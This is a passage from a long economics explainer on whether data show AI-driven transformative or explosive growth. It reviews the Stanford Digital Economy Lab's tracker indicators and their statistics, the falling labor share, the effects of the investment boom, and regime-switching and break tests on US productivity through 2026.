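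Commenters in the forum thread also disagreed about how much weight the tests deserve. One considered them evidence against an early singularity and, on economic grounds alone, would probably put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%. The thread also includes the objection that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of recent data and made strong assumptions about the form of technological change. On this view, the tests are not inherently more trustworthy than Roodman's projection from world history, which assumes less about the mechanism.

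Another difficulty is that the elasticity may change as machines improve. Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft that once needed two pilots. Removing one doubles the output per pilot, but removing the other leaves the flight with no pilot. Data from the first change would show technology making pilots more productive, but would give little indication that it could later replace them.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) develops a model in which this can happen across the economy. Machines and workers are perfect substitutes within each task, but the tasks complement one another, so capital and labor can look hard to substitute at any given moment. The economy also generates data, which makes capital more productive. As capital accumulates and becomes more productive, substitution within tasks eventually dominates, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Unlike Nordhaus's model, this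 one does not require an elasticity above one or a fixed rate of outside progress, and can reach a singularity even if additional data have steeply diminishing returns. An estimated elasticity of 0.3 would therefore be strong evidence against Nordhaus's mechanism but only weak evidence against this one.

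## The Stanford tracker: testing twelve indicators each month

Nordhaus's results end in the mid-2010s, before the recent advances in AI. In June, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a dashboard that applies similar tests to new data every month. The lab first called it the Takeoff Tracker but had renamed it the Transformation Tracker by July.

The tracker looks for signs of "transformative AI", which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab defines as an economic transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. This definition covers more than a singularity, since a sudden jump to steady growth of 10% a year would probably qualify even if growth never accelerated again.

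New technologies usually become better and cheaper first, then firms adopt them and invest, and productivity and employment change last. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), collects indicators for every stage of this sequence. The Stanford tracker concentrates on the last stage, where a transformation would eventually have to appear. Its indicators therefore respond more slowly than measures of AI capabilities, but they reflect the economy more directly.

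### Which indicators the lab chose

The lab started from Nordhaus's six tests and kept three of them.

| Nordhaus's indicator | In the tracker |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor | Dropped, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret |
| Productivity growth | Kept, as TFP growth |
| Capital share | Kept |
| Ratio of capital to output | Dropped, because theory does not settle which way it should move |
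| Information capital's share of all capital | Kept, as three separate series |
| Productivity growth missing from official data | Dropped, because regular estimates are hard to find |

The lab then added seven series: output growth, labor productivity growth, the real interest rate on ten-year government bonds, growth in energy consumption, growth in electricity generation, and two measures of how much of an industry's supply chain still depends on workers.

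The capital share is harder to interpret because the tracker drops the elasticity. A rising share fits Nordhaus's mechanism only if the elasticity is above one, and none of the tracker's indicators can be used to check this.

### Tracing labor through the supply chain

A fully automated computer factory may still depend on workers at its suppliers. The network-adjusted capital share measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital, after counting the product's suppliers, their suppliers and so on.

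| Company | Paid to owners of capital | Paid to workers | Paid to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler, which receives $100 | $40 | $0 | $60 |
| Chipmaker, which receives $60 | $25 | $20 | $15 |
| Chemical company, which receives $15 | $6 | $9 | $0 |
| Total | $71 | $29 | – |

Capital receives all the income the assembler itself generates, but the network-adjusted share is only 71%. Real supply chains also contain loops. Chipmakers buy computers, for example, so economists have to solve for every industry's share at once.

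The share reaches 100% only when no company in the chain needs workers. Machines could then produce more machines in the way Trammell and Korinek describe. Trammell, who works on the tracker, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2026 interview that nothing has yet been completely automated in this sense. He put the network-adjusted share for US computers and electronic products at about 50% and called it very stable.

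The tracker includes the capital share for electronics manufacturing and the highest capital share in any sector. These two series could reveal a change that the national capital share misses. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that in every standard model of automation and growth, labor's share falls toward zero once automation is advanced enough. But Trammell told Patel that fully automating some supply chains would have an ambiguous effect on the national capital share. People might soon have all the automated goods they want and spend their extra income on services they prefer to get from other people. The national capital share could then stay flat or even fall. Trammell thinks new kinds of automated goods would more likely keep attracting most spending.

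### How an indicator gets its rating

The lab rates each indicator as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong evidence of transformation. The procedure has six steps:

1. Convert each share p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). A share must stay between 0% and 100%, but its logit can take any value, as a growth rate can. This step does not apply to the growth and interest rates.
2. Fit a straight-line trend to the data through 2019, usually starting in 1997. Deviations from the trend can persist, because the model lets each one depend on earlier ones. This is an autoregressive, or AR, model.
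3. Use the fitted model to simulate many alternative histories, and fit the same model again to each of them. The results vary, which shows how uncertain the original estimates are.
4. Simulate what would happen after 2019 in each case, with values fluctuating around the trend's level in 2010.
5. Average both the actual data and the simulations over one year, to reduce short-term noise.
6. Find where the actual average falls among the simulated ones. At or below the 20th percentile, the evidence is contradictory. From the 80th percentile it is mild, and from the 95th it is strong. Anything else is neutral.

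The fourth step has the largest effect on the results. In an invented example, a share's trend is 40% in 2010 and rises by about 0.3 percentage points a year. The logit of 40% is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405, and the trend adds 0.0125 to it each year. Each year, 60% of the deviation from the trend carries over to the next, and new shocks have a standard deviation of 0.04, so the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.04/√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.05. Uncertainty about the trend's level in 2010 increases the spread of the simulations to about 0.055.

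The 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the center, at a logit of −0.405 + 1.645 × 0.055 = −0.315. This converts back to a share of 42.2%. The table compares the 2026 thresholds with those from a forecast that extends the old trend and is less certain because it looks further ahead.

| Percentile | Forecast held at the 2010 level | Forecast that extends the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 20th | 38.9% | 43.3% |
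| 50th | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| 80th | 41.1% | 46.5% |
| 95th | 42.2% | 48.1% |

If the share follows its old trend, it reaches 44.9% in 2026. The tracker would rate this as strong evidence, but measured against the extended forecast it would be neutral. The trend had already passed 42.2% in 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release. Allowing for random deviations, an indicator like this would get a strong rating in 2026 about 98% of the time even if nothing had changed.

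The ratings also assume that shocks fade. If the shocks in this example were permanent, they would accumulate. Even a share that started at its 2010 level in 2019 and had no upward trend would then pass the strong threshold about 20% of the time by 2026, four times the intended rate.

### Why the lab holds the forecast flat

One of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's two reasons for using the 2010 level concerns indicators that were falling before 2019. Suppose the invented share had been falling by 0.3 points a year, on a trend that would take it to 35.3% in 2026, but it recovered to 38% instead. Compared with that trend, the recovery would count as mild evidence of transformation, even though the share would still be lower than in 2010. The lab wants such an indicator to regain its earlier level first. Likewise, a rising indicator must fall back before it counts as contradictory evidence.

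The lab also wants persistent trends to count as evidence. In Nordhaus's simulation, the capital share rises for decades before growth becomes extreme. The early stages of a transformation might therefore look like the continuation of an old trend, and a test that treated every old trend as normal could miss them.

Both reasons are sensible, but the second makes a strong rating easy to misread. A long-running rise is evidence that the share is not stable, but it does little to show whether the cause is an approaching singularity or something else, such as weaker competition or an older shift toward software. Publishing a second rating based on the extended trend would show whether an indicator had risen faster than before.

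### The readings so far

At launch, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) rated seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong, as of May 2026. By July 1, six were neutral, four mild and two strong.

| Indicator | Rating on July 1, 2026 | Recent behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
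| Labor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Real ten-year interest rate | Mild | High, but not clearly outside its historical range |
| Capital share | Strong | Still on its long upward trend |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest sector | Neutral | Flat, and below its earlier peak |
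| Information-processing equipment as a share of nonresidential equipment | Mild | Back to its level in the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and R&D as a share of private nonresidential fixed assets | Strong | Still on its long upward trend |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

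No indicator gave contradictory evidence, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". The lab's summary page, *AI Economic Indicators*, still carried that conclusion in November 2026. The lab has promised a working paper with more detail on the method.

Both strong ratings went to series continuing a long rise, the pattern the flat forecast favors. Neither rating shows that the rise has sped up. The ratings for output and productivity, where a sharp rise would be hardest to explain away, are all neutral.

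Only the interest rate rating changed between the two sets, from neutral to mild, though the lab's description of interest rates stayed the same. A small movement can push an indicator across the 80th percentile, so a change of category may not reflect a large change in the indicator.

### Labor's share of US income

More recent figures are consistent with the rising trend in the capital share. Workers received 53.0% of the value of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This was the lowest share since the series began in 1947. FRED's *Business Sector* (2026) shows that labor's share in the wider business sector fell in four of the five quarters through that quarter.

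Figures for the whole economy show a similar decline. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970. This year may be the first since 1929 in which employees receive less than half of this income. Domestic corporate profits reached a record 13.2% of it, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic.

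The decline started long before generative AI. Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* puts the nonfarm labor share at more than 64% in 2001. It has fallen by an average of about 0.44 percentage points a year since then, close to the rates Nordhaus found for 2000 to 2015. If all other income counts as capital income, as in Nordhaus's tests, the capital share is now 47%. If it kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 80% around 2100.

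But much of the income that does not go to workers goes to depreciation and taxes, which take about 17 cents and 10 cents of each dollar of gross income, according to estimates cited by Texas Border Business. Computers and software wear out or become obsolete quickly, so an investment boom in them raises depreciation and therefore the gross capital share. After adjusting for depreciation and taxes, profits, interest and rent have also grown, from about 17% of net income in 2000 to 22.6% recently.

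Economists still debate the causes and size of the decline. Cheaper computing power is one explanation. The Hindustan Times also lists imports from lower-cost countries, the growth of very productive "superstar" firms and weaker unions. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel about research that finds no decline when accounting methods are held constant.

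Revisions add to the uncertainty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated labor's share of nonfarm business output at 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026. It later called the third quarter's 53.0% the lowest on record, so it must have revised the second-quarter figure upward by more than 0.2 points. That revision is large because the share has fallen by less than half a point a year since 2001.

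### What an investment boom can do to the indicators

Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent the equivalent of 2.3% of US GDP on capital investment in the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.33% in 2025, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Most of the spending was in the United States, so this spending alone could raise information equipment's share of the capital stock.

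Prices can also move the share, because the lab values capital at current cost. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that data-center construction had pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips. Suppose information equipment makes up 15% of all equipment and its price rises by 10% while other prices stay the same. Its share then rises to 16.3%, even though the quantity of equipment hasn't changed. Falling prices lower the share, so rapid technical progress can look like a shift away from computers. This may help explain why the share fell between 2000 and 2015.

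Electricity generation has a similar weakness. Data centers can raise demand for power long before they raise economic output, and electric cars or a hot summer can also raise demand. Total energy consumption is less sensitive to data centers, but it also depends on where the power comes from. Coal plants lose most of their fuel's energy as heat, so replacing coal with wind can reduce total energy use while electricity generation rises.

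The energy series are more useful for checking whether explosive growth has already begun. If the economy were growing by 20% a year, its energy use would rise very quickly unless it became far more energy-efficient. Ordinary growth in energy use is therefore evidence that the economy isn't growing that fast now, but it is little help in predicting the next decade.

The neutral productivity ratings are consistent with other evidence. Labor productivity growth since late 2019 has only matched the average since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Carollo and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth had been small so far and that the recent pickup probably had causes that predate generative AI.

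*The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), an Epoch AI report co-written by Trammell, estimates that official figures understate US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. That error is small next to the normal variation in growth, but the report finds that it could reach two points by 2028. An error that large could hide a substantial acceleration.

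The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since added a separate dashboard for benefits that GDP misses. It estimates the value of generative AI from how much money users would accept to give it up. The average value per user rose over the eight months to March 2026, then fell slightly between March and July. The 12 indicators do not yet include these estimates.

### Twelve tests at once

If the simulations are accurate, each indicator has a 20% chance of reaching the 80th percentile in an unchanged economy, so on average about 2.4 of the 12 should do so in any given month. The table compares the July ratings with the average number expected by chance.

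| Rating | Expected by chance | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.6 | 2 |
| Mild | 1.8 | 4 |
| Neutral | 7.2 | 6 |
| Contradictory | 2.4 | 0 |

Six of the 12 indicators were rated mild or strong. If the indicators were independent, six or more would reach those ratings by chance only about 2% of the time, which looks like fairly strong evidence that something has changed.

But the indicators overlap. Labor productivity depends on output, for example, and software appears in two of the capital series. Suppose the indicators formed four groups of three that always moved together: output and productivity, the capital shares, information capital, and energy and interest rates. Six or more high ratings would then require at least two groups to be high at once, which would happen 18% of the time. The real correlations are weaker, since the national capital share is rated strong while the two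 network-adjusted shares are neutral. The true probability is probably between 2% and 18%, before allowing for the flat forecast.

The flat forecast makes the count even less informative. Excluding the two indicators that were already on long upward trends, four of the remaining ten have high ratings. Chance alone would produce two on average, and would produce four or more 12% of the time even if all ten were independent.

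Repeating the tests every month creates more opportunities for false alarms. An indicator with a 5% chance of a strong rating in any one year has a 23% chance of at least one such rating in five years, if the years are independent. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks several indicators to avoid relying too heavily on any one, and cautions that its indicators are consistent with explosive growth but do not necessarily prove that it is coming. The lab rates each indicator by a formal rule but uses judgment to reach its overall verdict.

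### How much growth would trigger a strong rating?

The tracker could also miss a real acceleration for a long time. Suppose again that annual growth varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A mild rating for output would then require growth about 1.7 points above the 2010 level, and a strong rating about 3.3 points. If that level were 3%, the accelerating economy in the first section's worked example would take about 22 years to reach the mild threshold and about 32 to reach the strong one, although chance variation could push growth above either threshold in some earlier years.

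One reason is that each rating uses only the latest year of data. After 30 years, this economy would have about a 43% chance of a strong rating for output growth. The simple test of average growth described earlier has the same 5% false alarm rate but would detect the acceleration 93% of the time, because it combines all 30 years. The neutral ratings for output and productivity are therefore good evidence against explosive growth today, but weak evidence that a slow acceleration has not begun.

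## Telling a lasting acceleration from a business cycle

Output per hour can grow quickly for several years without any improvement in technology. Recoveries, layoffs and investment booms all raise measured growth temporarily, which can at first look like a new trend. Economists can estimate the cyclical part of productivity growth and subtract it, or use a model to test whether average growth has shifted. The late 1990s are a good test of both methods because US productivity growth nearly doubled, then fell back about ten years later.

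### How a business cycle can look like progress

Suppose a firm needs 90 workers for its current orders but keeps 100, because hiring and training replacements later would be expensive. Economists call this labor hoarding. If the firm makes 900 units a week, each worker makes nine. If it lets ten people go and still makes 900 units, output per worker rises 11% to ten. Spread over three years, that is about 3.5% a year. The firm has not improved its methods, and it cannot repeat the gain once the spare workers have left.

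A recovery can have the same effect without layoffs. If orders rise to 1,000 units, the 100 workers can meet them by working harder, and the firm may run its machines for two shifts instead of one. Official statistics measure the hours people work and the machines firms own, but not how intensively firms use them, so the extra output appears as TFP growth.

An investment boom raises GDP first and productivity later, if at all. Suppose companies start spending $100 billion a year on data centers, with $60 billion going to imported servers and $40 billion to American builders and engineers. Investment rises by $100 billion, but GDP rises by only $40 billion because it excludes imports. If companies spend the same amount the next year, the boom adds nothing to that year's growth, and if they spend less, it reduces growth.

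### Adjusting for how hard firms work

Nobody records effort or machine use across the whole economy, so economists need a substitute. Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball used hours per worker, which surveys do record. A firm that needs more output quickly can ask for longer hours, more effort and extra shifts, and it will usually do all three because relying on only one becomes expensive. Hours per worker therefore tend to rise and fall with effort and machine use.

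Fernald turned this idea into a quarterly series. For each industry, the method estimates how much utilization (how intensively labor and capital are used) rises when the workweek is unusually long. It then combines the industry estimates and subtracts utilization growth from TFP growth.

The table uses the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* data. The figures are annual rates for the business sector, and the middle rows show how much each source contributed to growth in output per hour.

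| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| From capital per hour and workers' skills | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| From higher utilization | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Utilization-adjusted TFP | 2.4 | 0.3 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −0.4 |

Output per hour grew by 2.0% over the four quarters, but higher utilization accounts for three-quarters of that. Adjusted TFP fell slightly.

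A single year of these figures is not very reliable. Technology surely did not get worse at a 2% annual rate in early 2026, so the last two quarters must contain errors or one-off disruptions. The method also assumes that a longer workweek means busier firms. If people worked longer hours for another reason, such as a shortage of new recruits, the adjustment could subtract too much. The adjustment also does not remove the effect of an investment boom on capital per hour, although that effect is outside TFP.

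### Testing for a break at an unknown date

Another approach is to ask whether average productivity growth has changed. If the economist knows in advance when the change would have happened, the test is simple:

growth in quarter t = μ + δ·D_t + random shock

D is zero before the date and one afterward, so δ measures the change in average growth. Dividing the estimate of δ by its standard error and squaring the result gives a Wald statistic. If growth has not changed, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

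The date of the change is usually unknown, so the economist tests every quarter and keeps the largest statistic, which calls for a higher threshold, as in the Zivot–Andrews test. If the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data, as is usual, the largest statistic exceeds the known-date threshold of 3.84 about a third of the time even when nothing has changed. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the threshold must rise to about 8.8, which means the estimated change must be about three standard errors from zero instead of two.

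*The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Bruce Hansen, 2001) applied such tests to monthly output per hour in US durable-goods manufacturing. It found strong evidence of a break between 1992 and 1996, and weaker evidence of breaks in the 1960s and early 1980s. The sector includes computer manufacturing, so a break there does not establish one in the whole economy.

A break in economy-wide productivity is harder to detect. Labor productivity grew by 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1996 and by 2.9% a year over the next ten years, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025). Suppose quarterly growth, expressed as an annual rate, varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The difference between the two periods then has a standard error of 3.5 × √(1/96 + 1/40) = 0.66 points. The increase of 1.4 points is 2.1 standard errors,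 which is enough to pass the test for a break at a known date but not at an unknown one, so the test for an unknown date could easily have missed the productivity boom of the 1990s even with all ten years of data.

The 15% rule also makes it harder to study AI's effect on productivity. Quarterly productivity data begin in 1947, so the last 15% covers about 12 years, and a standard test on the full series would exclude any break date after about 2014. Shortening the excluded period would allow later dates but would also raise the threshold.

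A recent study of investment shows how much searching for a break date can affect the p-value. In *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle*, Ziółko, Niedziałkowski and Szyma (2026) looked for a break in the correlation between growth in US information technology investment and growth in GDP. The largest Wald statistic, 9.69, was for a break in 2014, when the correlation fell from +0.45 to −0.12. A second test, comparing the periods before and after 2014, gave a p-value of about 0.2% before corrections for multiple testing, but it treated the date as known in advance. When the search is allowed for, using the usual 15% rule, a statistic of 9.69 has a p-value of about 3%. If the break is real, it came well before the current wave of AI investment.

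### Estimating a hidden growth regime

Break tests look for a past change, while a regime-switching model estimates the state of the economy in every quarter, including the latest. *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003) uses a regime-switching model with two hidden states, high and low trend growth. The Cleveland Fed's version estimates these trends at 3.0% and 1.3% a year.

Each new quarter changes the estimate in two steps. The model first allows for a small chance that the economy has just switched states. It then compares how likely the new figure would be in each one:

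new odds of high growth = old odds × (likelihood of the figure under high growth / likelihood under low growth)

Distinguishing high growth from low growth takes a long time with productivity data alone. In the last three quarters of 2023, productivity grew by an average of 3.6%. With the same standard deviation of 3.5 points, each quarter's figure was about 1.2 times as likely under high growth as under low growth. Ignoring the chance of a switch, the three quarters together would have raised a 10% probability of high growth to only about 17%. If growth then averaged exactly 3.0%, the probability would take almost five years to rise from 10% to 50%, and more than nine years to reach 90%.

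Kahn and Rich found that productivity data alone were not enough to identify the shifts, so they added consumption and workers' pay, both adjusted for inflation and measured per hour worked. In standard growth theory, both should grow at the same rate as productivity in the long run. Short-run disturbances affect the three series differently, so a shift that appears in all of them is more likely to be lasting. If the three were equally noisy and their noise were independent, the wait for a 50% probability would fall from nearly five years to about a year and a half. In practice the noise is correlated, so the gain is smaller. The model also includes hours worked relative to trend, to help identify the business cycle.

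Relying on pay data could be a weakness if AI causes the acceleration. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages grow only 80% as fast as output, and workers' share of US income has been falling for years. Productivity rose 2.1% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, while real hourly pay rose 1.0%, according to The Tribune. In a model where pay keeps up with productivity, a boom that mainly benefits owners of capital could look like slower trend growth.

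#### How to read the probability

A 41% probability of high growth means that, if trend growth is always either 3.0% or 1.3% a year, there is a 41% chance that it is currently 3.0%. This is not the probability that AI will cause a boom. The best estimate of current trend growth is the weighted average, 0.41 × 3.0 + 0.59 × 1.3, or 2.0% a year.

The model also identifies only three lasting shifts between 1947 and 2019: a slowdown in 1973, a speed-up in 1997 and another slowdown around 2005. That is too few to estimate precisely how often shifts happen or how long each regime lasts.

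### Recognizing the speed-up of the 1990s

The Cleveland Fed tested how quickly the model would have detected past shifts by rerunning it on the data available each August.

| Shift in trend | First clear sign | Close to the estimate made with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up in 1997 | August 1998 | August 1999 |
| Slowdown in 2005 | August 2006 | August 2007 |

The model therefore needed about two years in both cases. Kahn and Rich originally calculated that it would have detected the speed-up within one quarter.

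Two years is quick for an economic trend, but it was a large part of this period of fast growth. When *The New York Times* reported in March 2000 that productivity was finally showing the effect of computers, the period had only about five years left.

Forecasters had to learn about the shift without knowing that the new trend would be close to 3%. A common way to model this kind of learning is a Kalman filter, which in its simplest form moves the estimate of trend growth part of the way toward each new figure:

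new estimate = old estimate + k × (latest growth − old estimate)

The value of k depends on how noisy the data are and how much the trend tends to move. If k is 10% a year and growth jumps from 1.5% to 2.9%, the estimate of trend growth will have reached only about 2.1% after five years. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2007) found that a rule like this, applied to the data available at the time, closely matched economists' long-run forecasts in the 1970s and 1990s. This suggests that economists had good reason to adjust slowly, since a new trend is hard to distinguish from a run of good quarters.

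The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) describes a similar exercise with a different regime-switching model. With data ending in 1997, the estimated probability of high growth was rising but well short of certainty, and it was higher for labor productivity than for utilization-adjusted TFP. With today's longer record, both measures clearly indicate high growth in those years. The exercise used revised figures that nobody had in 1997, so detecting the change at the time was harder than these results suggest.

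The models have also produced false alarms. The Cleveland Fed notes that several early signs of a change later disappeared, mostly around major turning points such as the recession of 2007–2009. In 2021, extreme swings during the pandemic caused the model to show some indication of faster trend growth, but this had mostly reversed by 2022.

### How revisions changed the verdict on 2023

In August 2024, the Cleveland Fed's model still indicated low trend growth, despite the strong figures for 2023. Three months later, its estimated probability of high growth was 41%. The new data included one more quarter, but the main change was a revision to the national accounts going back to 2018. The revision raised annual productivity growth since late 2019 by 0.21 percentage points, consumption growth by 0.28 points and pay growth by 0.35 points. Because the model uses all three series, the revisions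 to consumption and pay may have mattered more than the revision to productivity.

The US result is particularly sensitive to revisions because recent productivity growth is almost exactly midway between the two trends of 1.3% and 3.0%. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, just past the midpoint of 2.15%. In the simplified calculation with productivity alone, this revision raises the probability of high growth from 38% to 54%, assuming even odds at the start and one regime for the whole period.

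Later figures have also moved by more than the differences economists are trying to detect:

| Annualized growth | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity, Q1 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Labor productivity, Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| GDP, Q2 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| GDP, Q3 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The first row comes from Quartz (2026) and the second from The Tribune. The third-quarter figures will probably change again. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its estimate of productivity growth, an annual rate of 3.6%, on November 5, almost three weeks before GDP was revised up. Unless hours worked are also revised up, the next estimate of productivity growth should be higher.

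### What the data show since 2023

GDP growth has varied widely from quarter to quarter. It was 0.1% at an annual rate in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The latest figure of 4.3% is probably not a measurement error, because a separate estimate that adds up incomes instead of spending gave 4.4%, according to the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But even an accurate figure for one quarter is weak evidence of the trend.

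Averages over several years are more informative. The table shows annual growth in the business sector from Li (2026), *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*. TFP is again adjusted for utilization.

| Period | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Q1 2023–Q2 2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Output per hour has grown one percentage point faster per year since 2023 than in the previous period, but total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for only 0.2 points of the increase. During the boom around 2000, productivity growth was 1.8 points higher than in 2005–2022, and TFP accounted for 1.5 points of that difference. Li attributes 1.3 points of annual growth since 2023 to capital investment and higher utilization, nearly double their earlier contribution.

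The published estimates of the current regime show the same split:

| Estimate | Data through | Series | Probability of high growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland Fed | Q3 2024 | Productivity, consumption and pay | 41% |
| San Francisco Fed | Q4 2025 | Labor productivity | 57% |
| San Francisco Fed | Q4 2025 | Utilization-adjusted TFP | 21% |

The San Francisco Fed found neither of its probabilities high enough to conclude that a new regime had begun. Adjusted TFP has since had two poor quarters, which would probably lower the 21% estimate. Strong labor productivity growth in the third quarter may have raised the 57% estimate.

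### How much growth comes from AI investment?

AI investment has grown very fast. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga found in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) that purchases of computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. In the first quarter, total private fixed investment grew by 7.1%, but it would have fallen without the 7.6 percentage points that information technology investment contributed.

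The boom has continued in 2026. Investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, and software investment at 9.6%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). These figures come from the first GDP estimate, before the upward revision to software investment.

The contribution to GDP is much smaller, because the United States imports a large part of the equipment. When a company buys a foreign server, the purchase adds to investment and the import subtracts the same amount, so the two cancel out. Kommersant's *Интеллект мешает росту* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from US growth in the third quarter. The article misleadingly presents this as evidence that AI investment is holding growth back. Without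 the imports, US growth would not have been 5.8%, because the matching investment would have disappeared too.

Capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft rose from 1.33% of US GDP in 2025 to 2.3% in the first nine months of 2026. If GDP grew by about 6% before adjusting for inflation, the increase in their spending equaled about 1.1 percentage points of that growth. If half of the increase went to imports, the domestic contribution was a little over half a point, or about a tenth of growth in current dollars. This rough estimate includes some spending abroad, which could make it too high, and excludes other companies, which could make it too low. If equipment prices rose, the contribution to real growth would be smaller.

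Data centers can add to GDP again once they start selling services. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that this contribution could be about as large as the investment. But a new data center that sells the same amount every year raises the level of GDP but not its growth rate. For the growth rate to keep rising, companies would need to add capacity ever faster or use it to make the rest of the economy more productive.

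### Has a new productivity trend begun?

#### The case for a new trend

The San Francisco Fed compares the present to the mid-1990s. Labor productivity began to outpace TFP around 1996, when firms were investing heavily in computers, and the broader gains became clear only later. Companies may be investing in AI now because they expect a similar boom. On this view, TFP growth should be weak at this stage.

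Supporters also point to the technology industry. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He inferred that AI was contributing a lot to productivity growth. But output per worker also rises when firms shed workers they hired during the pandemic. Brown thought this explained earlier cuts but not the more recent ones, since the industry was booming.

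Other arguments rely less on AI. According to Haver Analytics, Trump administration economists expect tax cuts to encourage investment and deregulation to make the economy more efficient. The Cleveland Fed also points to the increase in new businesses since the pandemic and the possibility that official statistics miss much of the investment in software, training and reorganization. If so, the statistics could understate output growth while firms prepare to use AI.

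#### The case for a temporary rise

In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (Center for Strategic and International Studies), Philip Luck argues that productivity growth has risen mostly because firms have been releasing hoarded labor. Productivity growth rose from about 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% after 2022, but output growth barely changed. Instead, annual growth in hours worked fell by about 1.3 percentage points. In 1995–2000, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year from a norm of 3%.

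Luck then compared industries and found that growth in hours worked slowed the most after 2022 in those that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries would have a larger slowdown in hours or faster productivity growth. One of the measures came from about two million conversations with the AI model Claude. When Luck included labor hoarding and AI exposure in the same regressions, only hoarding predicted the slowdown in hours.

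This is good evidence against a large effect of AI on whole industries by 2024, when the detailed data end. It is less informative about 2025 and 2026, when the models became much more capable and more firms used them. Hours can also grow slowly because firms cannot find more workers, rather than because they are releasing surplus staff. Li notes that unemployment has been stable because the supply of workers and the demand for them have slowed together.

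Li's own comparison of industries gives a mixed result. AI adoption is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. The contribution of professional services to productivity growth rose more from the pre-pandemic years to 2024–2025 than that of any other industry. The contributions of the other three did not grow faster. Industry averages could hide large gains at a few firms, but only if those gains were small relative to the industry.

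Luck found that growth in the capital stock had slowed, whereas Li credits investment with raising productivity. Both can be right, because labor productivity depends on capital per hour worked. If growth in hours slows by more than growth in capital, capital per hour grows faster than before.

Timing is another reason for doubt, since the causes Carollo and colleagues consider most likely predate generative AI. The Cleveland Fed suggests that the end of pandemic supply problems contributed to strong growth in 2023. It also notes that the information technology revolution began in the 1970s but raised productivity growth only in the late 1990s.

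The evidence therefore supports a modest rise in labor productivity growth but not yet faster technological progress. If utilization explains most of the rise, productivity growth should weaken once firms can no longer work their staff and equipment harder. If AI is the cause, utilization-adjusted TFP should recover even after utilization stops rising.

### Why a step to faster growth would not be enough

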